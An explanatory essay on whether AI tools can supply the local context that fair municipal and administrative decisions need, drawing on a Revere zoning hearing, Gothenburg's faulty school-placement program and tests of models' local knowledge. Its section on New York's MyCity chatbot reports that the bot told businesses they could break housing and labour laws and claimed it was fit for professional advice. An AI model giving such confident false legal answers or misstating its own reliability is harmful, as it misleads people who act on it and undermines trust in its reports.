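# Whether AI tools can capture the local context needed for fair decisions in municipal and administrative hearings

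## What a hearing decides and what local context means

An administrative hearing is a proceeding in which a public body takes evidence and argument before deciding a particular matter, such as a building permit, a welfare benefit, a school place or a penalty. The decision-makers may be elected councillors, appointed volunteers or salaried officials. They rely on a file of documents and on what people tell them at the hearing. Some public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, chiefly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs produce text from patterns in their training data and from the user's input. A common objection is that such a program lacks local knowledge. The strength of that objection depends on which facts matter to the decision and how those facts reach the decision-makers.

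### A garage in Revere

On 28 May 2025, a homeowner in Revere, a small city just outside Boston, Massachusetts, asked the city's Zoning Board of Appeals for variances, which are permissions to depart from the zoning rules on one piece of land. He wanted to build a three-car garage and widen the dropped kerb in front of it. According to the Revere Journal (2025), he argued that this would free two parking spaces overall, because the garage would take three of his cars off the street and the wider dropped kerb would remove one on-street space. He also said that houses around his already had garages and that his in-laws, who often came to look after his two children, struggled to park. Two neighbours spoke in his favour.

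Then the ward's councillor, Joanne McKenna, spoke against him. She had at first seen no problem with the proposal and had told the family they had plenty of room. Neighbours had since told her that the applicant was running an illegal Airbnb on the third floor and wanted the parking for his guests. She added that the city had "supposedly" issued a cease-and-desist order. The newspaper's account mentions no document supporting these allegations and no reply from the applicant, and the board made no finding on them. Other residents raised different concerns. One said an earlier renovation of the house had caused runoff onto her property, and she feared a garage would leave her mother, who lived there, surrounded by ice in winter. Another regretted the steady loss of green space and trees. Nearly all of them said they sympathised about the parking.

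The applicant asked to withdraw "without prejudice" so that he could talk to the neighbours and change his plan, and the board voted to let him. He needed the vote because *Section 16* of the Massachusetts zoning act lets an applicant withdraw freely only until the notice of the hearing appears, and requires the board's approval after that. A refusal on the merits would have blocked a favourable decision for two years, unless a large majority of the board found specific and material changes and the planning board consented. By allowing the withdrawal, Revere's board left the applicant free to reapply without that restriction and decided nothing about the garage, the letting or the water.

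McKenna's first impression was reasonable given the papers. According to the City of Revere's *Zoning Board of Appeals* page, an applicant must file photographs, the building inspector's reasons for refusing a permit, and a plot plan stamped by a surveyor or engineer. The plan must show the dimensions of the lot, its open space, its parking spaces and the exact distance to buildings next door. The list of required documents doesn't cover drainage or who sleeps on the third floor.

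Many matters can be decided from the file alone. The Revere Journal's *Brief Meeting for the Zoning Board* (2026) describes a nine-minute session in April 2026 in which the same board granted its only request, a side-yard variance for a resident who wanted to enclose a porch. The board also approved a rear extension without asking any questions on the night it heard the garage case.

### How a hearing runs

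The neighbours knew to come because the law requires someone to notify them. Massachusetts requires notice in print, by posting and by mail to the parties in interest, and an applicant in Revere must get from the assessors a certified list of the owners next door and the owners next to them. Branse (2025), in *Public Hearing Procedures*, an outline for land-use boards in neighbouring Connecticut, says a notice must be detailed enough for the public to prepare intelligently. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Variances*, a flowchart of the steps as they stood before a change in the law in 2026, gives deadlines of 65 days from the petition to the hearing and 100 days to the decision.

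*Zoning Boards of Appeals* (Zizka, 2024), Connecticut's training material for board members, describes a hearing structure that is typical, although details differ from state to state. The applicant speaks first, the parties may question those who present, and the public must be able to inspect everything that the board will consider. This evidence and argument form the record, which is the material formally before the decision-maker, and the decision must rest on it. The record closes when the hearing does. After that, staff and consultants may still analyse what is in it, but nobody may add a new fact. The City of Revere's *Zoning Board of Appeals Agenda* (2024) sets an earlier deadline for documents, which the board will not consider if they arrive less than seven days before the hearing. At the meeting on the garage, the board postponed another resident's carport case for a month because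 the resident's engineer had not delivered the structural documents in time.

Board members may visit the site, but with restrictions. Bertotti (2024), in *Land Use Commissioner Training Webinar*, treats a site walk as a public meeting. The board gives notice of it, the applicant and the public may attend, and the members stay together, take notes and ask no questions. They do not visit after the hearing has closed. These rules are meant to give everyone who votes the same information and to let the parties know what it is.

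The ban on private (*ex parte*) communications has the same purpose. Zizka defines these as any exchange about a pending application between a board member and anyone else, including another member, outside a meeting or hearing. A member who receives an email about the case should hand it in for the record and not reply privately, because a court may overturn a decision that seems to rest on secret information. The ban applies only to those who decide the case, so a ward councillor with no vote on the board could still ask neighbours about a garage. Practice in Revere seems looser than Zizka's Connecticut advice. The chairman disclosed at the same meeting that he had spoken to the ward councillor about a proposed duplex and that the councillor had no objections.

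The closed record matters for software too. If a board member asks a chatbot with web search about an applicant a week after the hearing, the results may be true, local and highly relevant, but the applicant has had no chance to see or answer them, just as if a neighbour had phoned the board member with the information.

The board then states its findings and why they satisfy the legal test. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* required a board to find that the soil, shape or topography of the particular land, and not of the district generally, made literal enforcement a substantial hardship, and that a variance would do no substantial harm to the public good. Four of five members had to agree. A person who loses can go to court within a short period. For special permits, a related kind of permission, a court opinion on FindLaw quotes a limit of twenty days. The court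 then checks the findings against the test. In Counsel Stack's text of *Mitchell v. Board of Appeals*, an earlier case about Revere's board, a judge had upheld a variance after finding that the lot was useless except as a site for a single house. The appellate court would not sustain the judgment because the statute also required circumstances of soil, shape or topography, so even detailed and accurate local information may not meet the legal test.

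### Why a garage gets a hearing and a tax rise does not

A change to the tax on every house in a city affects far more people than a decision about one garage, yet it is usually made without individual hearings. The explanation in American law comes from two disputes over property tax in Denver.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. Owners had thirty days to object in writing, and the published notice promised that the council would hear their objections. A group of them filed eleven objections, one of which was that some owners were charged for more benefit than their land received and that plots charged equally did not benefit equally. The council then met in special session without telling them, resolved that nobody had complained about how the cost was divided,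 and confirmed the charges.

The Court held the assessment void. When a legislature lets a subordinate body decide whether a tax is owed, how much and by whom, the taxpayer must have an opportunity to be heard before the amount becomes final. The right to submit written objections is not enough. People must also be able to support their allegations "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal." The facts of the case suggest one reason, since the council misdescribed the objection it had in writing, and an owner in the room could have pointed that out. The same precaution would apply to a machine-made summary of objections.

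Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the right to a hearing. State boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty per cent, and an owner complained that it had not been heard first. Justice Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion against the owner. He conceded that the increase might be unjust to anyone whose property was already valued at its full worth, but said such owners had had the usual opportunity to protest their own valuations. He reasoned that a rule applying to more than a few people cannot wait until each has been heard, and that their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule. In *Londoner*, only a small number of people had been affected, "in each case upon individual grounds."

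By that division, the garage falls in the same category as the paving charge, while Revere's ordinance on short-term letting and the state's test for variances go with the forty per cent increase. The two cases set a constitutional minimum, and legislatures often grant more hearings than it requires. A hearing is justified because the answer depends on facts that differ from one plot or person to the next, and those facts are also the least likely to appear in any general body of text.

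### Four kinds of local context

Local context here means the facts about a place and its people that bear on a particular case. These facts fall into four kinds, all present in the garage case: local rules, physical facts, community conditions and personal circumstances. Separating them is useful because each kind reaches a decision-maker by a different path.

Even when a local rule is written down, someone has to work out which provisions apply and how they apply to the building. The ordinance that the City of Revere (2021) adopted on short-term letting requires an owner to register a unit, pay $200 a year and pass an inspection before advertising it, with a fine of $300 a day for letting an unregistered unit. But it exempts a bedroom or attached apartment that guests can reach through the owner's own home, so whether the alleged letting on the third floor needed registration may depend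 on how guests get up there. McKenna, who wrote the ordinance, told the board that an owner also needs adequate parking. The ordinance has no parking clause, but it requires short-term lets to comply with zoning law, which has parking requirements.

Physical facts concern the land and what stands on it. A surveyor measures and draws some of them, such as the width of a side yard. Where the water went after the last renovation is also a physical fact, but in the reported hearing the only source for it was the woman who said the water had run onto her property.

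Community conditions are facts about life in a neighbourhood, such as how scarce parking is in the evening, how much greenery has been lost in ten years, or whether visitors on short lets are changing a street. They seldom concern a single plot, and residents can disagree about them in good faith. Residents can also be mistaken or self-interested, so a board has to weigh their testimony as it would any other.

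A good part of the evening was spent on the applicant's children, in-laws and cars. These were personal circumstances, and they could hardly have won him the variance, because the test then in force required any hardship to arise from the land. Zizka quotes a blunter Connecticut court ruling that personal hardships, "regardless of how compelling", are no ground for a variance. But in a hearing about a disability benefit or a child's transport to school, such circumstances may be nearly the whole case. The law determines which local facts matter, so a decision-maker who had every fact about a street would still have to know which ones to set aside.

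### How a language model comes by local facts

A language model can get a fact about Revere from its training data, from the prompt, from retrieval or from a web search.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. The model tends to learn reliably what recurs across thousands of pages, such as the general idea of a variance. But a setback distance in one city's code may appear on only two or three pages, and the model can substitute a figure that is common elsewhere. Rules can also change after the training text was collected. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts Zoning Updates* (2026) reports that the governor signed a new variance test into law on 9 July 2026. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Mass. General Laws c.40A § 10*, with effect from 1 July, "practical difficulty" replaces substantial hardship. The board weighs the benefit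 to the applicant and the public, including the interest in producing housing, against the detriment to the neighbourhood. Soil, shape and topography are now factors the board may consider, along with financial hardship. Without other help, a model whose training ended in the spring would apply the old test to the garage, and its answer might not reveal the mistake. Board members had to learn about the change too. The Cape Cod Chronicle's *Major Changes Made To State Zoning Law; Will Benefit Housing Development* reports that one town's lawyer held a training session for its boards on 3 August.

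The prompt is whatever a user gives the model for a particular task. An official could paste in the new statute, the plot plan and the photographs for the model to work from. The model might well have reached the councillor's first conclusion, that there was plenty of room, if it had only the Revere file. If the prompt had also included a transcript of the hearing, the model would have had the same words as the board, but it could not have watched the speakers, and it could have questioned them only if someone relayed its questions.

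Retrieval automates part of this. Software searches a collection of documents, such as a city's code and minutes, picks the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model to answer from. The result can be no more current or complete than the collection, and even official sources can be out of date. On 14 August 2026, five weeks after the governor's signature, the Massachusetts Legislature's web page for section 10 still showed the old test. A retrieval system that drew on that page would have supplied superseded law. But a system with access to Revere's registry of short-term rentals could have checked in seconds whether the house was on it, which nobody at the reported hearing seems to have done.

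Web search extends the collection to the open internet. One opponent said the applicant advertised for guests across North America, and if she was right, a search might have found the listing. It would not have found the runoff, which, as far as the report shows, only one family remembered until one of them spoke. More computing can't recover a fact that nobody has written down, so someone has to supply it.

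The board was in much the same position. Its members presumably knew nothing about the water on that property until the neighbour described it, and they heard from her only because a notice had gone out and she was free to attend. Once the newspaper had printed her account, a chatbot with web search could find it too. Hearings serve partly to put unwritten facts into words, so comparing a board that has held one with a model that has seen only the application measures the effect of the hearing more than the model's ability.

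### Two claims that come apart

People who object to AI in hearings often combine two separate claims. The knowledge claim is that AI tools cannot capture enough local context to decide fairly. The responsibility claim is that an accountable official must decide, however accurate the tool is.

If only the knowledge claim is true, the problem is what the tools receive or what they can do with it, and a city that fixed it with better records or a better model would have no remaining reason to keep a person as the decision-maker. If only the responsibility claim is true, a tool should not cast the vote even if it has the transcript, the registry and a drainage survey and judges variances better than five volunteers do. The applicant could still insist on a decision from someone who can be questioned about it and can lose office over it.

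Public officials can be accountable for a decision without knowing the local facts behind it. Denver's councillors were accountable in 1900, yet they confirmed a tax without listening to the people who paid it. In the Revere porch case, by contrast, the plans may well have contained everything that mattered, so a tool could plausibly have reached the right answer, but that would not have settled whether a tool should decide.

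The claims also call for different evidence. Accuracy tests bear on the knowledge claim, and a good enough result could refute it. They do not bear on the responsibility claim, which depends on what people may demand from those who govern them and on the law of delegation. That law determines when an official may hand a legal power to decide to someone or something else. In practice, the claims affect each other. An official who signs a draft without knowing enough about the street to notice what is missing has not really made the decision, even though they will answer for it afterwards.

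## Gothenburg: school places assigned by straight-line distance

On 30 April 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg published its decisions on which schools about 12,000 pupils would attend that autumn. Like the garage case in Revere, each decision was an individual matter, because it depended on where one child lived and what that child's parents wanted. But the city held no hearings before deciding. Parents had listed up to five schools the previous winter, and the school authority used a new program to match the lists to the free places. The program measured the distance between home and school in a straight line, which did not account for the large river that runs through Gothenburg.

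Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies how public bodies use algorithms, was one of the parents. She describes the case in detail in her chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). About a hundred children from Majorna, a district in the city centre, got places across the river at Lindholmen. The two look close on a map, but the children would have needed a tram, a bus and a boat to get there. Some children elsewhere got schools more than ten kilometres from home. Her son's class was split among eight schools, and four children from one block had places at four of them. That split doesn't prove an error, because neighbours may ask for different schools and a full school has to turn some children away. It is harder to explain the hundred places across the river in the same way.

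The program was ordinary code, not a language model. It applied rules that people had written to addresses, parents' wishes and the number of places at each school. According to Kronblad, it contained no artificial intelligence and learned nothing from data. It got distances wrong because the rules specified straight-line distance, which was the wrong measure.

### The number of misplaced pupils

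The figure of 12,000 comes from the city's statement of 20 May, Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), which announced new decisions for some pupils. Thirteen per cent had got none of the schools they asked for, up from 4 per cent the year before, even though parents could now name five schools instead of three. About 875 people had appealed. Nils Kaiser, the official in charge, apologised and said the authority should have made sure every pupil got a school near home.

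The number of misplaced pupils is less certain, because the figures cover different groups. The city looked for pupils whose school was too far away. Kronblad puts that group at 450, while Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyte* (2020) gives about 500 new decisions, including some for pupils who had a right to a different school for other reasons. A seminar page, Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), gives more than 1,000, counting every child placed in a school that lawful code would not have assigned. A document from Sveriges riksdag, the Swedish parliament, gives more than 1,400. That is close to 13 per cent of the families who made a choice, so it may be the number who got none of the schools they chose, which would have happened to some of them under a correct program too.

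A firm total of affected pupils would require running a corrected program on the original applications. A place given to one child is unavailable to others, so a single wrong distance can change which schools several pupils are assigned to, including some who live nowhere near the river.

### Straight lines and footpaths

Under the Swedish Education Act, a pupil goes to the municipal school that the parents want, unless this would override another child's legitimate claim to a school near home. The Act doesn't define "near home". According to Gothenburg's administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the meaning depends on local conditions, and setting the criteria is mainly up to each municipality, but a municipality can't prefer pupils merely because they live closest to a particular school. Kronblad adds that case law requires a city that ranks pupils by distance to use the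 walking or cycling distance.

Stockholm uses a criterion called relative proximity, which ranks pupils by how much further they would have to travel if the school turned them down. City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* defines it as a subtraction:

*distance to the alternative school − distance to the school applied for*

The alternative school is the one nearest to the child's registered address. If the child has applied to that school, the alternative is the next nearest that offers the right year. The child with the highest result gets the place, and the computer draws lots between equal results. In the city's example, Lucas lives 700 metres from the school he wants and 850 metres from his alternative, so his result is 150. Alice lives closer to the same school, at 500 metres, but her alternative is only 600 metres away, so her result is 100. Lucas gets the place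 because a refusal would add more to his distance from school.

How distance is measured can change who gets a school place, as this invented example shows. A child lives near a river, 0.8 km in a straight line from school A and 1.5 km from school B. School A is across the river, so the child would have to walk 5.0 km to reach it by the bridge, while the walk to B is 1.8 km. There are no other schools nearby. The child applies to B, which has one place left. Another applicant for that place scores +1.0 km whether distance is measured in a straight line or on foot.

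| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B | Child's claim on B | Rival's claim on B | Who gets the last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 km | 1.5 km | 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 km | +1.0 km | The rival |
| On foot | 5.0 km | 1.8 km | 5.0 − 1.8 = +3.2 km | +1.0 km | The child |

A is the child's nearest school by straight line, so the program treats the child as asking to travel further than necessary by applying to B. It gives the place at B to the rival and probably sends the child across the river to A. But B is the nearest school on foot, which gives the child a much stronger claim to it than the rival has. Gothenburg's ranking formula in 2020 may have differed from Stockholm's, but any ranking by distance can reverse the strength of children's claims in this way.

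Such an error can also be hard to find afterwards. Gothenburg's limit for a school near home was about two kilometres for the youngest pupils, four for years 4 to 6 and eight for years 7 to 9. If the invented child is starting year 7, a 5 km walk is within the limit, so a search for pupils placed too far away would miss this child, who lost the place at B only because of the measurement.

Walking distance is not hard to compute. Stockholm measures it along its traffic office's network of pedestrian and cycle paths, and its 2022 rules expressly exclude straight-line distance. Gothenburg likewise specified, in a May 2020 statement, the walking or cycling route as the measure for the right to a nearby school. This local context was therefore public and measurable, and a programmer could have encoded it. But someone had to notice that the program used a different measure from the city's rule,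 and to realise how that would affect school placements in a city with a river through it.

### Warnings that the authority ignored

According to Kronblad, the city's auditors criticised the school authority for ignoring warnings from headteachers and the software's developers that the system calculated straight-line distances. The auditors also found that it took too little account of parents' wishes and used wrong addresses for some schools. The case is weak evidence that software can't capture local context, because the developers knew what the program was leaving out.

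The authority sent out the decisions after only a few spot checks. Its procedure required staff to refer any placement that went against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they had not done so. The person who formally made the decisions had never seen them, so having someone accountable on paper made no difference to the result.

According to the audit, the authority had avoided reviewing the placements because it feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual ones. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), a summary of an outside review commissioned by the authority, gives that fear some support. The reviewers found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers, although a sample of cases turned up no pupil who had wrongly gained a place that way. Instructions changed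 during the work, and staff disagreed about how far they could consider a pupil's special circumstances. Without a case-management system, they also risked missing central information or changing decisions without good reason. Someone checking the list might well have caught the river crossings, but the review gives little reason to think that staff would have treated all the pupils alike.

In March 2021 the auditors issued their most severe grade of criticism against the committee of politicians responsible for the schools, but still recommended that the city discharge it from liability (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). The announcement refers to serious failings in the handling of school choice but doesn't mention distance, so the detail about straight lines comes from Kronblad's account of the full report.

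The city repaired some of the damage. It reviewed the year 4 placements of pupils who had not appealed as well as those who had, and let families choose between the old place and the new one. It also promised that no other pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep, which ruled out a fresh allocation. By July the authority had dealt with about 2,100 requests to change school and refused 1,600 of them, many because the schools were full.

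An internal audit led to further changes. In Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), the head of the authority promised rules that followed the Education Act more clearly and more information for the politicians. The next year, the share of pupils who got none of their choices fell from 13 to 5 per cent, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021). But there were nearly 2,000 fewer pupils to place, and the authority had added places in crowded areas, so the improvement doesn't measure how much harm using straight-line distance had done.

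### A lawsuit without the code

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. Winning an appeal against her son's placement would not have corrected the system's other errors, so she asked the administrative court to review the legality of the whole process, including the code. If she won, the city would have to allocate every school place again. She argued that the program disregarded parents' wishes, used straight-line distance, and had made the decisions itself. Swedish municipalities could not lawfully let software make such decisions until July 2022.

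She had repeatedly asked for the code but had received neither it nor a formal refusal. Instead, she submitted statistical reports on the actual placements and argued that certain instructions must have produced them. Such a reconstruction is limited because more than one set of instructions can produce similar results, and a parent normally knows only one child's address, wishes and placement. To show that a school had admitted pupils in order of straight-line distance, a complainant would need the addresses and wishes of everyone who had applied there.

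The city replied that the program had only supported decisions made by people, and that it had done its best to follow parents' wishes. It submitted no evidence for either claim, and the court did not require any. Because the parties disagreed about the facts, the court held that Kronblad had to "disprove the claims of the authority" and prove that software had made the decisions. It found her analysis of the results insufficient and did not ask the city for the code. The city could therefore withhold the evidence most likely to settle the dispute without hurting its case.

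Kronblad appealed, arguing that the court should have investigated the matter itself and shifted the burden of proof to the city. The administrative court of appeal refused to hear the case. She then applied to the Supreme Administrative Court and, when the auditors published their report, submitted it as new evidence. That court also refused to hear the case, without giving reasons, and no court ever ruled on whether the code was lawful.

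### The judgments of 2024

On 17 June 2024, four years after the failed placements, Gothenburg's administrative court (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg) annulled two of the city's school decisions, but for a different fault. It ruled for two families whose children were about to start preschool class, the year before year 1. Each child had an older brother with a place at the school the family wanted. The city's criteria put such siblings first, followed by relative proximity, absolute proximity and finally a lottery. In practice, the city had put pupils with "guaranteed places" above the siblings. These pupils had no school, or only one, within the distance the city counted as near home.

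The court held that the city's rules did not allow guaranteed places as a first criterion. The criteria the city had adopted didn't include such places, although they were arguably a sensible response to local geography, since they protected children who might not get a nearby school under an ordinary ranking. Neither judgment mentions straight-line distance or the 2020 software.

The second case, also before Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), involved personal circumstances that a map of footpaths would not show. A single mother explained that she could not take her two children by tram to schools in different districts and still get to work, or collect them before after-school care closed. The court recorded this but decided the case on the brother's school place. It also could not give the daughter the school her mother had asked for, because in this type of review a court can annul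 a municipal decision but can't replace it.

Both judgments also state a rule on proof that is more favourable to complainants than the one Kronblad encountered. A complainant must normally show that a municipality's decision is unlawful, but the burden can shift, and the municipality must be able to account for the basis of its decision where the type of decision and the objections call for it. The court cited a precedent from 2010, so this rule was available when Kronblad sued. But the families in 2024 had an easier task, because the city told the court how it had ranked the pupils and the judges only had to compare this with the published criteria. In Kronblad's case, the ranking method itself was in dispute.

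### Ignoring as an explanation

Kronblad later studied the case with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring. Their 2024 paper in *MIS Quarterly* examines why public institutions failed to deal with an error that was so easy to understand. They argue that organisations ignore information that is inconvenient or doesn't fit their view of the world. *When justice is blind to algorithms* (2024), a summary from the Swedish research centre SCDI, describes how such practices turn a system into a "black box" whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Kronblad describes the Gothenburg program, which was simple, as a white box that people had wrapped in black paper.

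Her chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad traces this through each institution. The school authority first avoided the problem by dismissing the warnings and choosing not to look at the results. It then concealed the program by withholding the code from people who asked for it, telling the politicians too little and describing the system as mere decision support. The court applied rules of proof designed for paper files, which let it decide the case without examining the program. Behind this, the researchers see a wider denial that the law needs to change when software exercises public power. They distinguish the social injustice of the wrong placements from the legal injustice of having no way to correct them. Kronblad considers the second more serious because some errors are inevitable.

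The explanation fits the events well, but it rests on one case, and its first author was both a parent and the litigant. Parts of the record also fit it badly, since the city apologised, commissioned two reviews and published their findings, and its auditors criticised it severely. The 2010 precedent suggests that the court already had a way to demand more from the city and didn't use it. If so, outdated law is only part of the reason. In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, more bluntly blames an incompetent local authority that never included the river in its program. Kronblad would agree that the technology was not the main problem, but she would disagree that better officials are enough, since an affected family has no way of knowing whether it has them.

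She proposes that the authority should bear the burden of proof when it decides by algorithm, and that courts should be able to review the legality of code directly. Either change would have helped in Gothenburg, where reading the code could have shown which distance the program used. Correcting the placements would have been harder than finding the error, because by the time the auditors reported in March 2021, the children had been at their new schools for most of a year, and a lawful reallocation would have moved many of them again.

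## New York's business chatbot and tests of what models know about particular places

Gothenburg's program misplaced children because people had given it the wrong measure of distance, whereas New York City's errors came from a language model. In autumn 2023 the city launched a chatbot on its MyCity website, running on Microsoft's cloud service, to tell business owners which rules applied to them. The chatbot decided no cases, but it often got published rules wrong, and these are the most accessible kind of local context.

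### Seven questions about the law in New York

Most of the answers below come from The Markup's investigation *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), which the nonprofit newsroom reposted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, got the two answers on lockouts and rent when she tried the chatbot herself.

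| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there a limit on residential rent? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
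| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

The funeral rule applies across the country, so the chatbot's errors went beyond local law. Its answers on vouchers and cash would have been right in many other American cities, and the model may have lacked the local rules and given the usual ones instead. Yet Quartz pointed out that the city's own website describes discrimination by lawful source of income, which includes vouchers, as illegal since 2008. The city had promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Either that collection lacked the right page, the software failed to retrieve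 it, or the model contradicted it. Users had little chance of telling which, because the chatbot often gave no links.

Repeating a question was a poor way to check the chatbot's answers. It once gave a reporter the right answer on vouchers, but when ten Markup staff members separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on a false answer, although the head of a restaurant trade group said a business owner had told him about inaccuracies.

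### A pilot that ran for two years

City officials defended the chatbot as a pilot that would improve. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online and promised at a press conference on 2 April 2024 to fix its problems, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. A reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

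The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 it extended the service to general government information. By then the common complaint was that the chatbot gave no answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a weekly review of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It failed on 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. When the auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot apologized that the topic was outside its knowledge, but when they asked again it gave a detailed reply. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one about a "5 year old kid" worked. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning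 disabilities or with English as a second language.

The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions gave an accuracy of 84.8 to 92.7 per cent in August 2025, and the office had also left out answers it had marked as having "Room for Improvement". The office and the auditors also disagreed about what to divide by when reporting user ratings. Over two months people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively, which is 71 per cent of the ratings but about 2 per cent of the questions. Neither percentage measures accuracy well, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, while a landlord who gets a plausible false answer has no reason to complain.

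In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had removed it by 4 February, with a notice that the beta test had ended. The city remained interested in AI, and in July City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described a mayor under pressure both to expand its use and to restrict it.

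### One question about 3,108 counties

A city's chatbot can fail for reasons specific to that chatbot, such as a badly chosen set of web pages, so researchers have tried to measure what the underlying models know about many places. In an early attempt, *Exploring the limitations in how ChatGPT introduces environmental justice issues*, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, about environmental justice issues in each of the 3,108 counties of the contiguous United States. Environmental justice concerns whether pollution falls more heavily on poor people and minorities.

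The model gave an answer specific to the place for 515 counties, or 17 per cent, and only general remarks for the other 2,593. Counties with low population density, low incomes and a high share of white residents were less likely to get a specific answer. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers use environmental justice questions to reveal geographic biases in ChatGPT* (2023), more than 90 per cent of the people in Idaho and New Hampshire lived in counties that got no specific answer, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in California and Delaware.

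The researchers suspected that the model had seen less text about rural and poor places, which is plausible but hard to confirm without the training data. They checked whether each answer was specific, but not whether it was true. For a county like Loving, Texas, which has 83 residents, a general answer may be the most honest one available. The figures are now a record of what one model from 2023 could recall.

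### Recalling local facts

A much larger test, *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), appeared in November 2025. It put 14,782 questions about 526 US counties to 13 language model set-ups, two of them with web search. About two-fifths of the questions came from the census and similar statistics, such as a county's median household income. The rest came from local newspapers and Reddit forums for particular places, and were about events, local government and community life. Another model judged the answers to this second group, and agreed with human checkers in 96 per cent of a sample. A numerical answer had to be within 2 per cent of the true figure to count as correct.

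Only two models took the test both with and without search:

| Model | Web search | Correct, non-numerical | Correct, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 56.8% | 12.8% |

The best scores in the test were 56.8 and 15.5 per cent. Search made GPT-4.1 better with numbers and worse with everything else. Gao and colleagues put Gemini's gain from search at 13.6 points, but that figure compares it with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain over the same model without search was 4.3 points.

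Few county officials could give a median income to within 2 per cent from memory, so the low numerical scores without search are unsurprising. It is more worrying that GPT-4.1 attempted every numerical question and got 94 per cent wrong, while the older GPT-4o declined about 60 per cent. In a hearing, a refusal would prompt someone to look up the figure, whereas a false number could enter the file unchecked. The poor results with search are harder to excuse, since much of this information is public.

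Gao and colleagues conclude that the design of current models is unsuited to local reasoning, partly because the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen family did no better than the smaller ones. That conclusion seems too strong. They did not give the models the relevant census table or news story, so the test can't show whether the models reasoned poorly or failed to recall or find the facts. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search considerably better.

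Larger models did generally score higher on *UrbanPlanBench* (2025), which tests general planning knowledge. Its questions come from Chinese urban planning exams and cover principles and regulations that apply well beyond one town. Still, 68 per cent of the models scored below 45 per cent on both the fundamentals and the part on management and regulations.

### Recalling the law of a place

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's knowledge of the law depends on where the user lives. They took 100 problems from people seeking legal advice on Reddit, removed clues to location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three leading models of late 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had to answer from memory, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the actual law.

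The citation or summary contained an error in 45 per cent of the answers for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. Some of these errors were small, as when one answer correctly said a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection. The rates for major errors alone were 24, 37 and 46 per cent. Housing, a frequent subject of local hearings, had the highest overall error rate of the four areas of law, at about 65 per cent.

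The Sydney results suggest that models do worse on laws that cover fewer people. The models cited Australia's national Fair Work Act 33 times and made errors in 39 per cent of those answers. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and were wrong every time. The acts cover different subjects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of population. If the pattern holds, models should do even worse on a town's bylaws, but Curran and colleagues did not test bylaws as a separate group.

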